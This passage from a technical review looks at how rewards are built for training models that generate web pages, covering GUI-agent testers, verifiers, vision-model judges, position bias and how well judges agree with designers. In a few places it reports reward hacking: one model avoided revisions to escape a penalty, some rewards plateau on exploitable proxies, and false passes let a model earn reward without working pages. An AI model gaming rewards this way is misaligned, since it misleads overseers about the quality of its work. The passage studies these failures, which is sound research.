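A tester produces a false pass when it accepts a broken application and a false failure when it rejects a working one. AesCoder's agent awards a point only after seeing a correct response, so it produces a false failure whenever it fails to operate a working page. Xiao and colleagues reply that a page an agent fails to operate may also be poorly designed. That is sometimes true, but an agent can also fail on a page that people would find easy to use, and training would then favour pages that suit the agent.

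Prepared checks are more consistent, but they can be too rigid. In an example from *WebVibe*, a search should reduce a list from eight rows to three. The browser cannot find the search field by its expected label, so the list stays at eight rows and the check fails, whether or not the search works. A model can learn to avoid this failure by using the expected label, which does little harm when the brief makes the label clear. It would do more harm with an open brief such as the mug shop, where several labels would be suitable.

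Lu, Ren and colleagues asked people to check the grades their system gave to GUI tests, and the checkers accepted between 89.6% and 92.2% of them. But the checkers judged each grade from a record of the test, without testing the sites themselves. If the agent never opened a site's shopping basket, for example, the record would not show that the basket was broken. The published grading prompt also mistakenly tells the model to record a pass if the test reveals a flaw. This may have had little effect on training, because the grade from 1 to 5 has its own scale, which is correct.

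Models can be unreliable even at reading the contents of a shopping cart from a screenshot. *WebTestPilot* showed five models the same screenshot ten times each and asked whether the cart held only one item. The models gave seven distinct answers. Small error rates also compound over a long test. If a tester judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps of a test right about 60% of the time.

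WebTestPilot reduces this problem by dividing the work between language models and ordinary code. A language model infers from a written specification what should be true after each action, and writes that expectation as code. A model then reads the relevant values from the page into a structured record, such as a list of products with prices and quantities, and ordinary code checks the record against the expectation. The tool can also recognise that two screens show the same basket at different times, which it needs for its before-and-after basket check.

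The study planted 100 bugs in four open-source web applications. WebTestPilot found 96% of them, and 96% of its alarms were correct. An earlier agent, PinATA, found 69%, and only 26% of its alarms were correct, so a reward based on its alarms would often penalise working applications. WebTestPilot also found 22 of the 23 bugs that the researchers recreated from public bug reports, while PinATA found 15.

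Those results depend on complete requirements. Using GPT-4.1, WebTestPilot completed every test in one comparison when it had the full instructions, but only 70% after the researchers randomly removed a tenth of the sentences. Real briefs often leave out much more. For example, the brief "a small online shop for handmade mugs" doesn't specify whether the basket should keep its contents after the customer closes the browser, so a tester would have to guess whether losing them is a bug.

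### Verifiers that look for evidence

Researchers face a similar problem when training computer-use agents, which carry out tasks in existing software. A screenshot may not show whether an agent saved a file or placed an order. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are inconclusive, it looks at earlier screenshots, and it operates the live system only as a last resort. To check whether an agent bought a book, for example, the verifier can open the order page instead of repeating the purchase.

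With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the verifier succeeded on 83.1% of desktop tasks and the acting agent on 55.9%. The verifier took 17.4 steps on average, and the acting agent took 28.5. This supports the idea that checking a task is often easier than doing it, but the idea applies less well to a generated shop, because the order page may be broken. For example, a page that displays "Order placed" whatever the basket contained would mislead a verifier that relied on it.

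*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a verifier decides what to check and when to stop. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes proves failure, but GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of every slide and reached no verdict. Without further training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the true outcome in 68% to 70% of cases, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks. Training the 4-billion-parameter judge on the results of its own checks raised its agreement to 74%. The trained judge also used about half as many tokens for inspection as GPT-5.4 did with worked examples.

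The gain was much smaller on web tasks, where agreement rose from 61.5% to 62.75%. The judge had trained only on desktop tasks, so training it on websites might help more.

Wang, Lu and colleagues then used the verifier as a reward for training another agent. The false-failure rate was 4.6% with the trained judge and 10.0% with the untrained one. Overall, 81.4% of verdicts agreed with the true outcome and 18.6% were wrong or unresolved. False failures can account for at most 4.6 percentage points of that 18.6% and unresolved verdicts for 0.4, so most of the errors must have been false passes.

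For training, the pattern of these errors matters as well as their number. Random errors make attempts harder to compare, but they tend to average out over many attempts. When the same error occurs every time, a false pass lets the model reliably earn reward without building a working shop, and a false failure steers it away from a design that may be good.

### Is testing during training worth the cost?

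Like Jiang and colleagues, *WebVibe* rejects GUI agents as a training reward and calls them "slow and unstable". Reinforcement learning for AesCoder took about seven days on eight graphics processors. Training in the WebGen-Agent study used only 500 briefs and still took more than a day on sixteen. WebTestPilot typically needs 29 seconds and 10,000 tokens per step, so testing one ten-step path through the mug shop would take nearly five minutes and about 100,000 tokens.

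Prepared checks remove most of this delay. *InterWebCoder* (2026) turns recorded interactions with real websites into tests, and rewards a model for the share of tests it passes and for visual similarity. It does not use a GUI agent, and it cut the time spent computing the reward by more than 97%, but training as a whole became at most 1.4 times faster. If grading did not overlap with the rest of training, it had taken only about 30% of the total time, and the rest went on work such as writing the pages and updating the model.

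The benefit of noisy testing is harder to establish. In the *VeriCUA* study, before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 tasks within four attempts. It solved 127 after training with a verifier that saw only screenshots, 128 with an untrained verifier that could also interact, and 132 with a trained version of the interactive verifier. Interaction helped little until the verifier had learned what to check, though differences of a few tasks could be due to chance. In the WebGen-Agent study, test grades helped most when combined with screenshot grades.

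Developers can repeat a doubtful test of a generated website by restarting the site from the same files. Comparing the verdicts reduces random errors but not consistent ones. By contrast, a verifier that inspects a computer after an agent has used it may get only one attempt, because its own clicks can change the evidence.

None of these studies trained the same model with all three kinds of tester, so their gains do not show which works best. Prepared checks are cheaper for behaviour that a developer can specify in advance, and a check that the basket keeps its mugs would be easy to add to a contract. Exploring agents are more useful for finding faults that nobody listed. Since they cost so much more, a developer could run them on only a sample of sites during training and turn the faults they find into new prepared checks.

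## Using a vision model's judgement as the reward

To rate qualities such as the mug shop's calm style, developers use a vision-language judge, a model that takes a prompt and screenshots and returns a score or a preference. How they ask for that judgement affects how accurate and stable the reward is.

### Ways of scoring a picture

The simplest method is to prompt a general-purpose vision model for an absolute score, as WebGen-R1 does with its 0-to-5 visual grade and AesCoder with its 100-point screenshot grade. This takes only one call per output, but the judge has to apply the same scale every time, and whole-number grades often tie. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, get finer scores from a judge that they trained to rate images from 1 to 5. Their reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.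 If the judge gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to 5, the reward is 4.4.

A pairwise judge looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. It needs no scale, but its choice can depend on which output comes first. *Think Before You Score* (2026) warns that such a judge could give contradictory rewards for the same pair. Pairwise judging also takes more calls. Giving each of 16 versions of the mug shop an absolute score takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

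A preference model is a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people prefer. It usually gives each output its own score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If shop A scores 2 and shop B scores 1, the formula predicts that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, so a high score does not by itself mean that a design is good. Adding the same constant to every score does not affect GRPO, because it subtracts the group's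 mean reward.

When the task is to copy a picture, a program can instead measure how close the output is to the target. It usually runs both images through an encoder, a network such as CLIP or DINO that turns an image into a list of numbers, and compares the two lists. This method doesn't work for the mug shop because its brief has no target picture. Even for copying tasks, resemblance is weak evidence of how well the output works. In *UI2App*, Chen and colleagues found that the shop that looked more like its target was the one with the broken basket.

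### Scoring one image or comparing two

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges on scoring outputs individually and on comparing them directly, using pairs of images and videos that people had already compared. When Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B switched from scoring to comparing, its agreement with people rose from 49.1% to 60.5% on generated images, from 58.3% to 83.7% on one set of edited images and from 57.0% to 61.5% on one set of videos. Another small open model reached 87.2% on the edited images by comparing them, while OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 75.5% with absolute scores. But one judge, already specially trained as a reward model, fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on the same edited images when it switched to comparisons.

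Ties probably explain part of the difference. An agreement of 49.1% is slightly below chance, which suggests that equal scores counted as errors. The pairwise judge also did worse when its instructions allowed ties. It declared a tie in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner, and its accuracy on those cases was 54.9%. Forcing it to choose raised its accuracy to 83.9%.

Comparisons were also more repeatable than absolute scores. Li, Qu and colleagues ran the same judge five times and measured its agreement with itself on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Across four datasets, agreement was 0.52 to 0.73 for absolute scores and 0.66 to 0.86 for comparisons. Rankings from comparisons also correlated at 0.86 with a public leaderboard based on human votes, while rankings from absolute scores correlated at only 0.36. This result is less secure, because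 the test covered only seven image editors and used a different judge model for each method.

These results concern evaluation, and a better evaluator may not be a better reward. Xu and colleagues trained an image generator against each of two reward models, one learned from human ratings on a five-point scale and the other from human choices between pairs of images. They report better texture and fewer flaws with the first, and suggest that ratings carry more information because they record how good an image is. Their published evidence is a set of example pictures. The raters also followed different instructions in the two datasets, so the rating format may not be the only cause of the difference. Both reward models scored one image at a time during the generator's training, so the experiment did not test a judge that looks at two images together.

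*WorldReasonBench* (2026) also found that pairwise comparisons and absolute scores suit different purposes when judging generated videos. Its best pairwise judge agreed with people 74% of the time, more often than any judge that gave absolute scores. However, the paper recommends absolute scores for training reward models because they are better calibrated.

### A critic that also gives advice

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) describes a system in which the judge both scores a web page and advises the model on how to improve it. The model writes a page and can then ask for feedback. A program renders the page and takes screenshots just after loading, one second later and two seconds later. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reads the brief, the code and the screenshots. It returns a single score and written suggestions, which the model can use to write another version.

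The reward is

R = visual score × length factor

The visual score is the average of the critic's scores for all versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It drops to 0 if any required screenshot is invalid, so it also acts as an execution gate. To discourage repetitive code, the visual score is multiplied by a length factor, which is 1 for responses of up to 12,000 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 14,000. A 13,000-token response with a visual score of 0.7 would earn 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

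The timed screenshots can reveal a broken animation or a page that goes blank after loading. But they are taken without clicking anything on the page, so the critic could only notice a broken checkout button by reading the code.

Revisions caused a different problem. A new version often scored lower than the previous one, even when the feedback was good. To encourage better revisions, Li, Zhang and colleagues first added a negative reward for those that made a page worse. The model then asked for feedback less often, because it could avoid the penalty by not revising. They describe this as reward hacking and report that it harmed performance.

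They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version. Otherwise, the model tries again, up to ten times, then stops with the best version so far. Because the reward averages the scores of the accepted versions, each accepted revision raises the visual score, and the model gains nothing by avoiding revisions. During training, the number of revisions rose and settled at about two per task.

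The rule guarantees rising scores but not rising quality, because the program never scores a page a second time. If ten revisions are exactly as good as the first draft and the critic's scores vary at random, the chance that at least one revision scores higher than the draft is 10 in 11. *Presenting a Paper is an Art* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for making slides that uses a gentler version of the rule. If a revision scores lower than the previous version, the system goes back to the earlier version and revises it again.

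The share of pages with valid screenshots rose from about 40% to about 80% during ReLook's training. Li, Zhang and colleagues credit both the zero score for failures and a prompt that tells the model to write code a browser can run.

For the final evaluation they used a held-out judge, meaning one that took no part in producing the training reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored pages from 0 to 100 on 300 tasks from a benchmark called ArtifactsBench. A separate benchmark ran unit tests on HTML tasks. The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

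| Version | Visual score | Unit tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.59 | 65.00% |
| Trained on the visual score alone | 24.89 | 63.25% |
| Full system, critic switched off after training | 25.44 | 67.50% |
| Full system, critic still giving advice | 27.88 | not run separately |

Using the visual score alone as the reward improved Gemini's ratings of the pages' appearance, but the model passed slightly fewer unit tests. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same reward raised the unit-test result from 57.50% to 61.75%, so it does not always lower test results. Much of the full system's visual advantage also depends on keeping the critic available, which raises the average time per request from 18 seconds to 123. Training also took a lot of compute, since half of its 64 graphics processors ran the critic.

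In a blind test, five people ran code from the trained and starting models for 100 tasks. The majority preferred the trained model's page on 50 tasks, saw no difference on 30 and preferred the starting model's page on 20. This is good evidence that the whole system made the pages noticeably better. The test did not include the model trained on the visual score alone, so it cannot show what the critic's advice or the acceptance rule added. Elsewhere in the paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues say they ran no additional human studies. They appear to mean checks of the Gemini judge, for which they rely on earlier work.

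### Finding local errors against a target image

A target image makes the goal more definite, but a program still has to decide which differences matter. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, March 2026) studies models that turn pictures of charts, tables and drawings into code. A text-based reward compares the generated code with the correct code, so it can penalise different code that draws the same picture and miss errors that are obvious once the code runs. In one example, a table with misplaced headers and wrong numbers scored 0.92 out of 1 for text similarity.

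Global image similarity can miss errors in a chart's data. Developers train encoders such as DINO to recognise the same content despite small shifts and changes of size, but a small shift in a chart can change the data it shows. One generated chart had a DINO similarity above 0.99 although its bubbles, vertical axis and colour scale were wrong.

Visual-ERM is a judge with 8 billion parameters that compares the two images and lists the errors. To create its training data, Liu, Ding and colleagues had strong models insert mistakes into correct code and collected natural mistakes from weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then labelled each error with a type, a location, a description and a severity from 1 to 3. The judge learned to reproduce these lists by training on about 340,000 image pairs.

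An image's accuracy score is 1 minus the ratio of its total error severity to the highest total in the batch. The reward is this score, plus 1 if the code renders. For example, a chart with one critical error and one minor error has a total severity of 4. In a batch where the highest total is 8, it gets 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for rendering.

Liu, Ding and colleagues then trained a chart-to-code model against each kind of reward. The text and DINO rewards rose quickly and levelled off, while the Visual-ERM reward kept rising. They interpret the plateaus as reward hacking, but the curves alone cannot establish this, because each one shows only the reward that the model was maximising. The benchmark scores are more informative:

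| Task and starting model | Before training | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Drawings, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

On charts, the DINO reward was a useful proxy even though it misses small errors, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it achieved more than three quarters of Visual-ERM's gain. On tables, where a wrong digit matters more than general appearance, it made performance much worse. The text reward lowered the table average to 74.8 and barely improved the text-similarity measure it was maximising. The table results are especially convincing because the benchmarks compare the output with the correct table and use no vision judge. For charts, a GPT model supplies half of each score and another GPT model labelled Visual-ERM's training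 data, but the other half of the score, which checks individual chart elements, also improved.

A separate test on 1,335 image pairs measured how well Visual-ERM judges. It scored 42 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, while the same model scored 5 before training and a general model almost thirty times its size scored 30. The reward, however, uses only the total severity of the errors. Visual-ERM's totals correlated with the experts' at 0.58, hardly better than the larger model's 0.56, so its main advantage as a reward may be its lower cost.

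The detailed error list is more useful as advice. When the untrained chart model revised its work three times using Visual-ERM's comments, its average score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, almost as much as with reinforcement learning. When it used its own comments, the average fell to 65.7.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

*UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to rebuild a web page from a screenshot and to improve an existing attempt. The reward comes from a tournament in which a judge sees the target with two attempts at a time and scores both. An attempt that fails to render receives −1. Any other attempt receives 1 point, plus 1 for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie.

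If four attempts have a clear order, their rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and GRPO gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A tournament does not require the judge to use its scale consistently from one comparison to the next. But it discards the size of the differences, so these advantages are the same whether the best attempt is excellent or barely better than three poor ones. Training used groups of 16, which require many comparisons, but these took only 2.2% of the time because writing and rendering the pages was much slower.

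When the task is to improve an existing page, an attempt that scores below that page receives a reward of 0. This resembles ReLook's failed penalty, but the model cannot avoid this one by declining to revise, because every such prompt requires a revision.

The comparison judge, Zhipu AI's vision model GLM-4.5V, initially agreed with people on only 62% of 100 test cases. Yang and colleagues then trained it on 8,500 comparisons labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and agreement rose to 94%, above GPT-5's 85%.

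They also compared their evaluation judge's absolute scores with human ratings on 80 difficult pages. The correlation was 0.65, and the rank correlation was 0.44. The judge gave at least 80 out of 100 to 98% of the pages that people considered good, but people gave lower ratings to about 18% of the pages that passed this mark. An absolute score like this is more useful for separating good pages from bad ones than for ranking the good ones, and a reward has to rank good pages late in training.

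Yang and colleagues compared rewards by starting each run from the same supervised model. Rewarding CLIP similarity left the model worse at rebuilding pages than it was before reinforcement learning. An absolute score from a vision model brought moderate gains, and the tournament did best. CLIP similarity varies little between good and bad pages. GPT-5 and an older open model had CLIP scores only 3.8 points apart, while a vision judge rated 89.7% of GPT-5's pages as successful and 41.9% of the older model's.

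The tournament may have outperformed absolute scores because its judge was better trained, because comparison is a better method, or both. The comparison judge had received extra training, while the absolute judge appears to have been the unmodified GLM-4.5V. Training used no KL penalty, so Yang and colleagues checked whether the model was taking one likely shortcut, placing elements at fixed coordinates to match the picture. The share of such elements fell slightly, from 0.7% to 0.5%.

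### Why a related judge is weak evidence

The ablations support training a judge on its task more strongly than they support any one scoring format. *RationalRewards* (2026) tests this directly with image generators. A specially trained judge with 8 billion parameters worked better as a training reward than a general one with 32 billion, which the study attributes to the smaller judge's more stable scores. But how convincing the gains in any of these experiments are depends on how reliable the judge used to measure them is.

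Suppose training raises the training judge's grade for the mug shop by 1 point, with 0.4 coming from better design and 0.6 from features that the judge overrates, such as large headings. A second judge that overrates the same features half as much would show a gain of 0.7, although the real gain is 0.4. Using the training judge again, as the WebGen-R1 study did, would show a gain of 1 point.

Related models seem to share preferences. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) had 12 vision models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's average quality, the study found that every model favoured its own captions. Some also favoured captions from related models, possibly because the models shared components and training data. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that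 Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own families, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved similarly to them. None of these studies tested judges on websites shaped by training, but their findings make it risky to assume that two related judges will make independent mistakes.

UI2Code^N's results for improving existing pages have this weakness, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the reward judge's training data and assessed whether each page had improved. The results for rebuilding pages are stronger, because the model gained between 6.4 and 9.5 points after reinforcement learning under each of four judges from different companies. The gain was smallest under GLM-4.5V, the model on which the reward judge was based, so there is no sign that this relationship inflated the result. People also rated the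 model's work on 69 page-editing tasks, and their average rating rose from 4.60 to 4.87 out of 5 after reinforcement learning.

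## How well automatic judges agree with people about design

If two designers prefer different versions of the mug shop, a judge that agrees with one must disagree with the other. The more often people disagree, the less often any judge can agree with all of them, so the natural standard for an automatic judge is how often people agree with each other.

### How far designers agree with each other

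In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers to each compare the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the screens, and both screens in a pair followed the same description. On average, two designers preferred the same screen 62.4% of the time.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

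alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha here is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When the designers also had to say whether the winner was "better" or "much better", alpha fell to 0.10. One designer chose "much better" in 0.2% of cases and another in 94%.

Agreement also depended on the type of screen. Pairs of designers agreed on 72% of forms, but on only 54% to 57% of login, camera and media player screens, so a mug shop's checkout form might be easier to reward reliably than its front page.

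The raters may not all have been experts. *DesignPref* says that each had at least a year of professional experience. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, report identical agreement figures, evidently from the same data, but describe the raters as ranging from students who had taken one introductory course to people with design-related jobs.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, recruited ten graphic designers with four to ten years of experience and split them into two groups of five. The designers compared posters, logos, social media posts and similar work made by four image generators. The comparisons covered nine criteria, two for overall preference and seven for specific qualities, with 80 briefs for each criterion. Each brief had four designs, so each designer compared six pairs per brief, and the researchers turned these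 comparisons into a ranking.

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two designers agree on the order of four out of six pairs, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The table gives the average tau for the seven specific criteria, with the equivalent rate of agreement between two designers.

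| Criterion | Kendall's tau | Agreement on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Requested text appears correctly | 0.224 | 61% |
| Layout follows the brief | 0.182 | 59% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Requested colours appear | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |

Designers agreed most about text and spatial accuracy, which they could check against the brief. Of the two typography criteria in the table, they agreed much more about missing or misspelt words than about the choice of font and spacing, where agreement was almost as low as for colour harmony. Each criterion had its own set of briefs, which may explain some of these differences.

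Zhu and colleagues also calculated tau for other kinds of preference. It was 0.14 for people ranking sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for crowd workers comparing the quality of generated images. Designers' agreement about graphic design is closer to the level for sushi than to the level for image quality.

### Judges and designers on the same pairs

Zhu and colleagues gave their pairs to nine existing systems and compared the results with the majority vote of the five designers. Six were open vision-language models, and three were dedicated scorers, such as models trained on people's choices between generated images. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the systems scored between 0.499 and 0.543. The best was HPSv2.1, which was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images.

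One of the scorers, LAION-Aesthetic-V2, rates the image without using the brief. It agreed with the designers only 41% of the time on whether the requested text appeared correctly, so it tended to rate the design with worse text higher. Using it as a reward could produce attractive posters full of misspelt words.

The test did not include commercial judges, but *DesignPref* tested two from 2025. Given no examples, GPT-5 correctly predicted an individual designer's choice 57.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.7%. Another designer's choice would have matched 62.4% of the time.

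Much of the open judges' weakness came from position bias, a tendency to choose an image because of where it appears in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and, if a judge picked the first image both times, counted the result as a tie worth half a point. Verdicts changed with the order in this way for 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the judge.

The rate of position bias in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL fell with model size, from 78% at 4 billion parameters to 68% at 8 billion and 46% at 32 billion. Overall agreement with the designers hardly changed, because agreement on the pairs judged consistently also fell, from 63% to 57%. A strongly biased judge probably gives consistent verdicts only when one design is clearly better, so those verdicts cover easier pairs.

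If a reward is based on comparisons, showing the judge the outputs in a fixed order lets position bias give some of them a lasting advantage. Randomising the order turns that bias into noise. Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage but takes twice as many judgements, and if the verdict changes with the order on most pairs, the results provide little information for training.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small network on the designers' choices, using image and text features from an existing model. The best of several versions reached 0.611 on validation data. They compare this with a ceiling of 0.741, which they describe as the accuracy of a single designer.

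That ceiling is too high, because the formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69. All five designers agreed on 17% of the pairs, four on 36% and only three on 47%. If each designer is compared with just the other four, and a 2–2 tie counts as half, these proportions give a score of about 0.60. By that standard, the small network agrees with the group about as well as another designer would.

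The network is still worse than a designer on the clearer cases. When four designers agreed, the fifth agreed with them about 71% of the time, whereas the network's published results imply that it did so about 64% of the time. When all five designers agreed on a pair, the network chose their favourite only 65% of the time.

### Why other studies report higher agreement

For AesCoder, Xiao and colleagues report 80.9% agreement between GPT and people, and 68.7% between the people themselves. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it follows the general preference more consistently than they do. Suppose each person picks the generally preferred page 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree when both pick it or neither does, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the generally preferred page agrees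 with each person 80% of the time. By the reported figures, GPT is therefore close to the best possible judge, unless the method of counting ties or combining votes raised its score.

*ArtifactsBench*, the benchmark used to evaluate ReLook, reports that its automatic judge agrees with people about 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge can agree with individuals that often only if two people would agree with each other at least 82% of the time. That is far above the 62% in *DesignPref*, so the *ArtifactsBench* comparisons must have involved clearer differences or verdicts combined from several people.

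The size of the quality gap has a large effect on agreement. In the app-screen data, a participant's choice matched the group's majority 77.7% of the time when the preference was strong and 66.9% when it was slight. Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with an automatic judge in *ImagenWorld*, where three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated images from 14 models. For nine of the ten models that generated images from text alone, the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and people's was between 0.70 and 0.81. For the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, it was 0.39.

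GPT-Image-1's images were nearly all good and their ratings varied less, which probably made them harder to rank. People also agreed less about them, with an alpha of 0.52 compared with 0.67 to 0.78 for the other models' images. Successful training creates the same difficulty because it makes the pages the judge has to rank more alike.

Jiang and colleagues tested WebGen-R1's reward on 101 websites and found a correlation of 0.762 with the combined ratings of three experienced front-end developers. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the reward would rank about 78% of random pairs of sites in the same order as the developers. But these sites came from a benchmark with 101 different briefs, while GRPO compares sites written for the same brief, which are likely to be more similar and so harder to rank. If some of the sites failed to build, their zero scores would also have raised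 the correlation without reflecting any judgement of appearance.

Floor plans give a judge more definite errors to find. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained small models to lay out blocks of flats. The evaluation judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was instructed to look for overlapping spaces, large gaps and poor access from corridors, all visible in the drawing. It agreed with practising architects on 77.5% of about 10,000 pairs. The paper calls these "model–architect pairs", which may mean that each compared a generated plan with an architect's corrected version. That would be an easier choice than one between two generated plans.

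The treatment of ties can change a result just as much. Kimi-VL had the lowest overall score of the six vision-language models on TASTE, at 51%, but it would have ranked first if inconsistent verdicts had been discarded. On the few pairs where its verdict stayed the same in both orders, it agreed with the designers 66% of the time, the highest figure of the six.

Ranking whole models is easier than choosing between two pages because errors average out over many comparisons. A judge that prefers the better model's page only 55% of the time would still pick the better model about 98% of the time after 400 independent comparisons. This judge would be useful for a leaderboard, but as a training reward it would put 45% of pairs in the wrong order. Even on a leaderboard, averaging would not remove a consistent preference for one model's style.

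The choice of raters may also affect agreement. Jiang and colleagues asked developers to rate function as well as appearance, while Zhu and colleagues asked graphic designers about separate visual qualities. HPSv2.1's poor result on TASTE suggests that preferences about general images predict designers' choices poorly. But neither TASTE nor *DesignPref* had ordinary users judge the same designs, so their results don't separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

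### Leniency towards visual defects

A judge may rate general appeal well and still overlook faults. *ImagenWorld* compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two, and did the same for the judge. On aesthetic quality, the judge's correlation with people was 0.62, higher than the 0.55 between people. The judge also agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other on how well the image followed the prompt and whether its content made sense.

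On visual defects the order was reversed, with 0.59 for the judge and 0.64 for people. The judge also rated images as freer of defects than people did, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a point on the raters' five-point scale. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues report that the judge penalised some faults too lightly, such as unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts.

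Equal leniency towards every output would not affect GRPO, but leniency towards particular faults would. If the judge overlooks a price label that overlaps a photograph of a mug, a shop with that fault can receive the same reward as a shop without it, or a higher reward if it is otherwise more attractive. The reward then does not discourage the fault. An average difference of 0.06 could come from slight leniency everywhere or, much more harmfully, from a few kinds of fault that the judge misses almost completely.

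### One shared standard or a reward for each person

Developers can respond to disagreement by looking for a shared standard or by fitting the reward to each person. Zhu and colleagues favour a shared standard. They looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers design A to B, B to C, and C to A. Designers who ranked at random would produce a cycle in about 21% of briefs, and the researchers expected more if the designers belonged to camps with opposing tastes. They found cycles in 6% to 15% of briefs, depending on the criterion. This fits a weak shared standard with individual variation around it, although the rate was clearly below random for only four of the nine criteria, and a panel of five may be too small to reveal camps.

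They recommend training a reward model on the share of votes instead of the winner alone. If three of five designers prefer shop A, the model learns a 60% preference, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in the Bradley–Terry formula. A 90% preference would correspond to a gap of 2.2. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so in a group of two both gaps would produce the same advantages. A developer who wants the update to reflect the strength of agreement would also have to change the rescaling.

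Peng, Bigham and Wu argue for personal rewards. In a follow-up study, 13 of the 20 participants returned to 106 pairs on which the group had split almost evenly. They saw their earlier choices, explained them and could change them, but they kept 92.7% of them. Seeing the earlier choices may have encouraged consistency, but the explanations also followed a pattern, with some people favouring light themes, simple screens or little imagery and others favouring the opposite. When Peng and colleagues split the briefs into two halves, a participant's emphasis on readability or visual polish in one half had a correlation of 0.92 with their emphasis in the other. For light or dark themes, the correlation was 0.53.

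These stable differences are compatible with the cycle results, since people can share a weak standard and still have lasting individual preferences. The practical value of a personal model in a reward depends on how much accuracy it adds.

Tailoring automatic judges to individual designers has so far improved accuracy only a little. In *DesignPref*, a separate model for each designer, trained on 360 of that designer's judgements, correctly predicted 60.2% of new choices. A single model trained on everyone's judgements reached 57.5%, even though it had twenty times as much data. Giving GPT-5 eight of a designer's earlier judgements as examples raised its accuracy from 57.7% to 58.9%.

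The 2026 study used a method that needs less data from each user. A new user compares eight pairs of screens, and the system then gives more weight to earlier participants who made similar choices. Before the user answers anything, the system weights all earlier participants equally and predicts the user's choices 61.1% of the time. After eight answers, this rises to 62.1%. Nearly all of the system's accuracy therefore comes from shared preferences. Even without personal information, it did slightly better than the separate models in *DesignPref*, although the test procedures may differ.

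A better model of shared taste could improve agreement more than personalisation has so far. The figures for strong and slight preferences imply that a predictor that always knew the majority's choice would match about 70% of individual judgements, or a few points fewer if each person's own vote were excluded from the majority.

Peng and colleagues also tested their system with 12 new users. For each request, it chose one of 16 generated screens. Its choices won 60.4% of comparisons with the alternatives, against 50.9% for those of a GPT-5.2 judge that had read the user's written preferences. This is encouraging evidence that the preference data improved what people received. But no version of the system chose screens without the eight answers, so the improvement may have come mostly from the shared data.

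The system personalises by selecting from finished screens, so it does not need to train a separate generator for each user. This suits an app that generates a new screen for one person. An online shop has to show the same design to many customers, so a shared standard is a better target, with the owner's preferences written into the brief.

### Agreement before and after training

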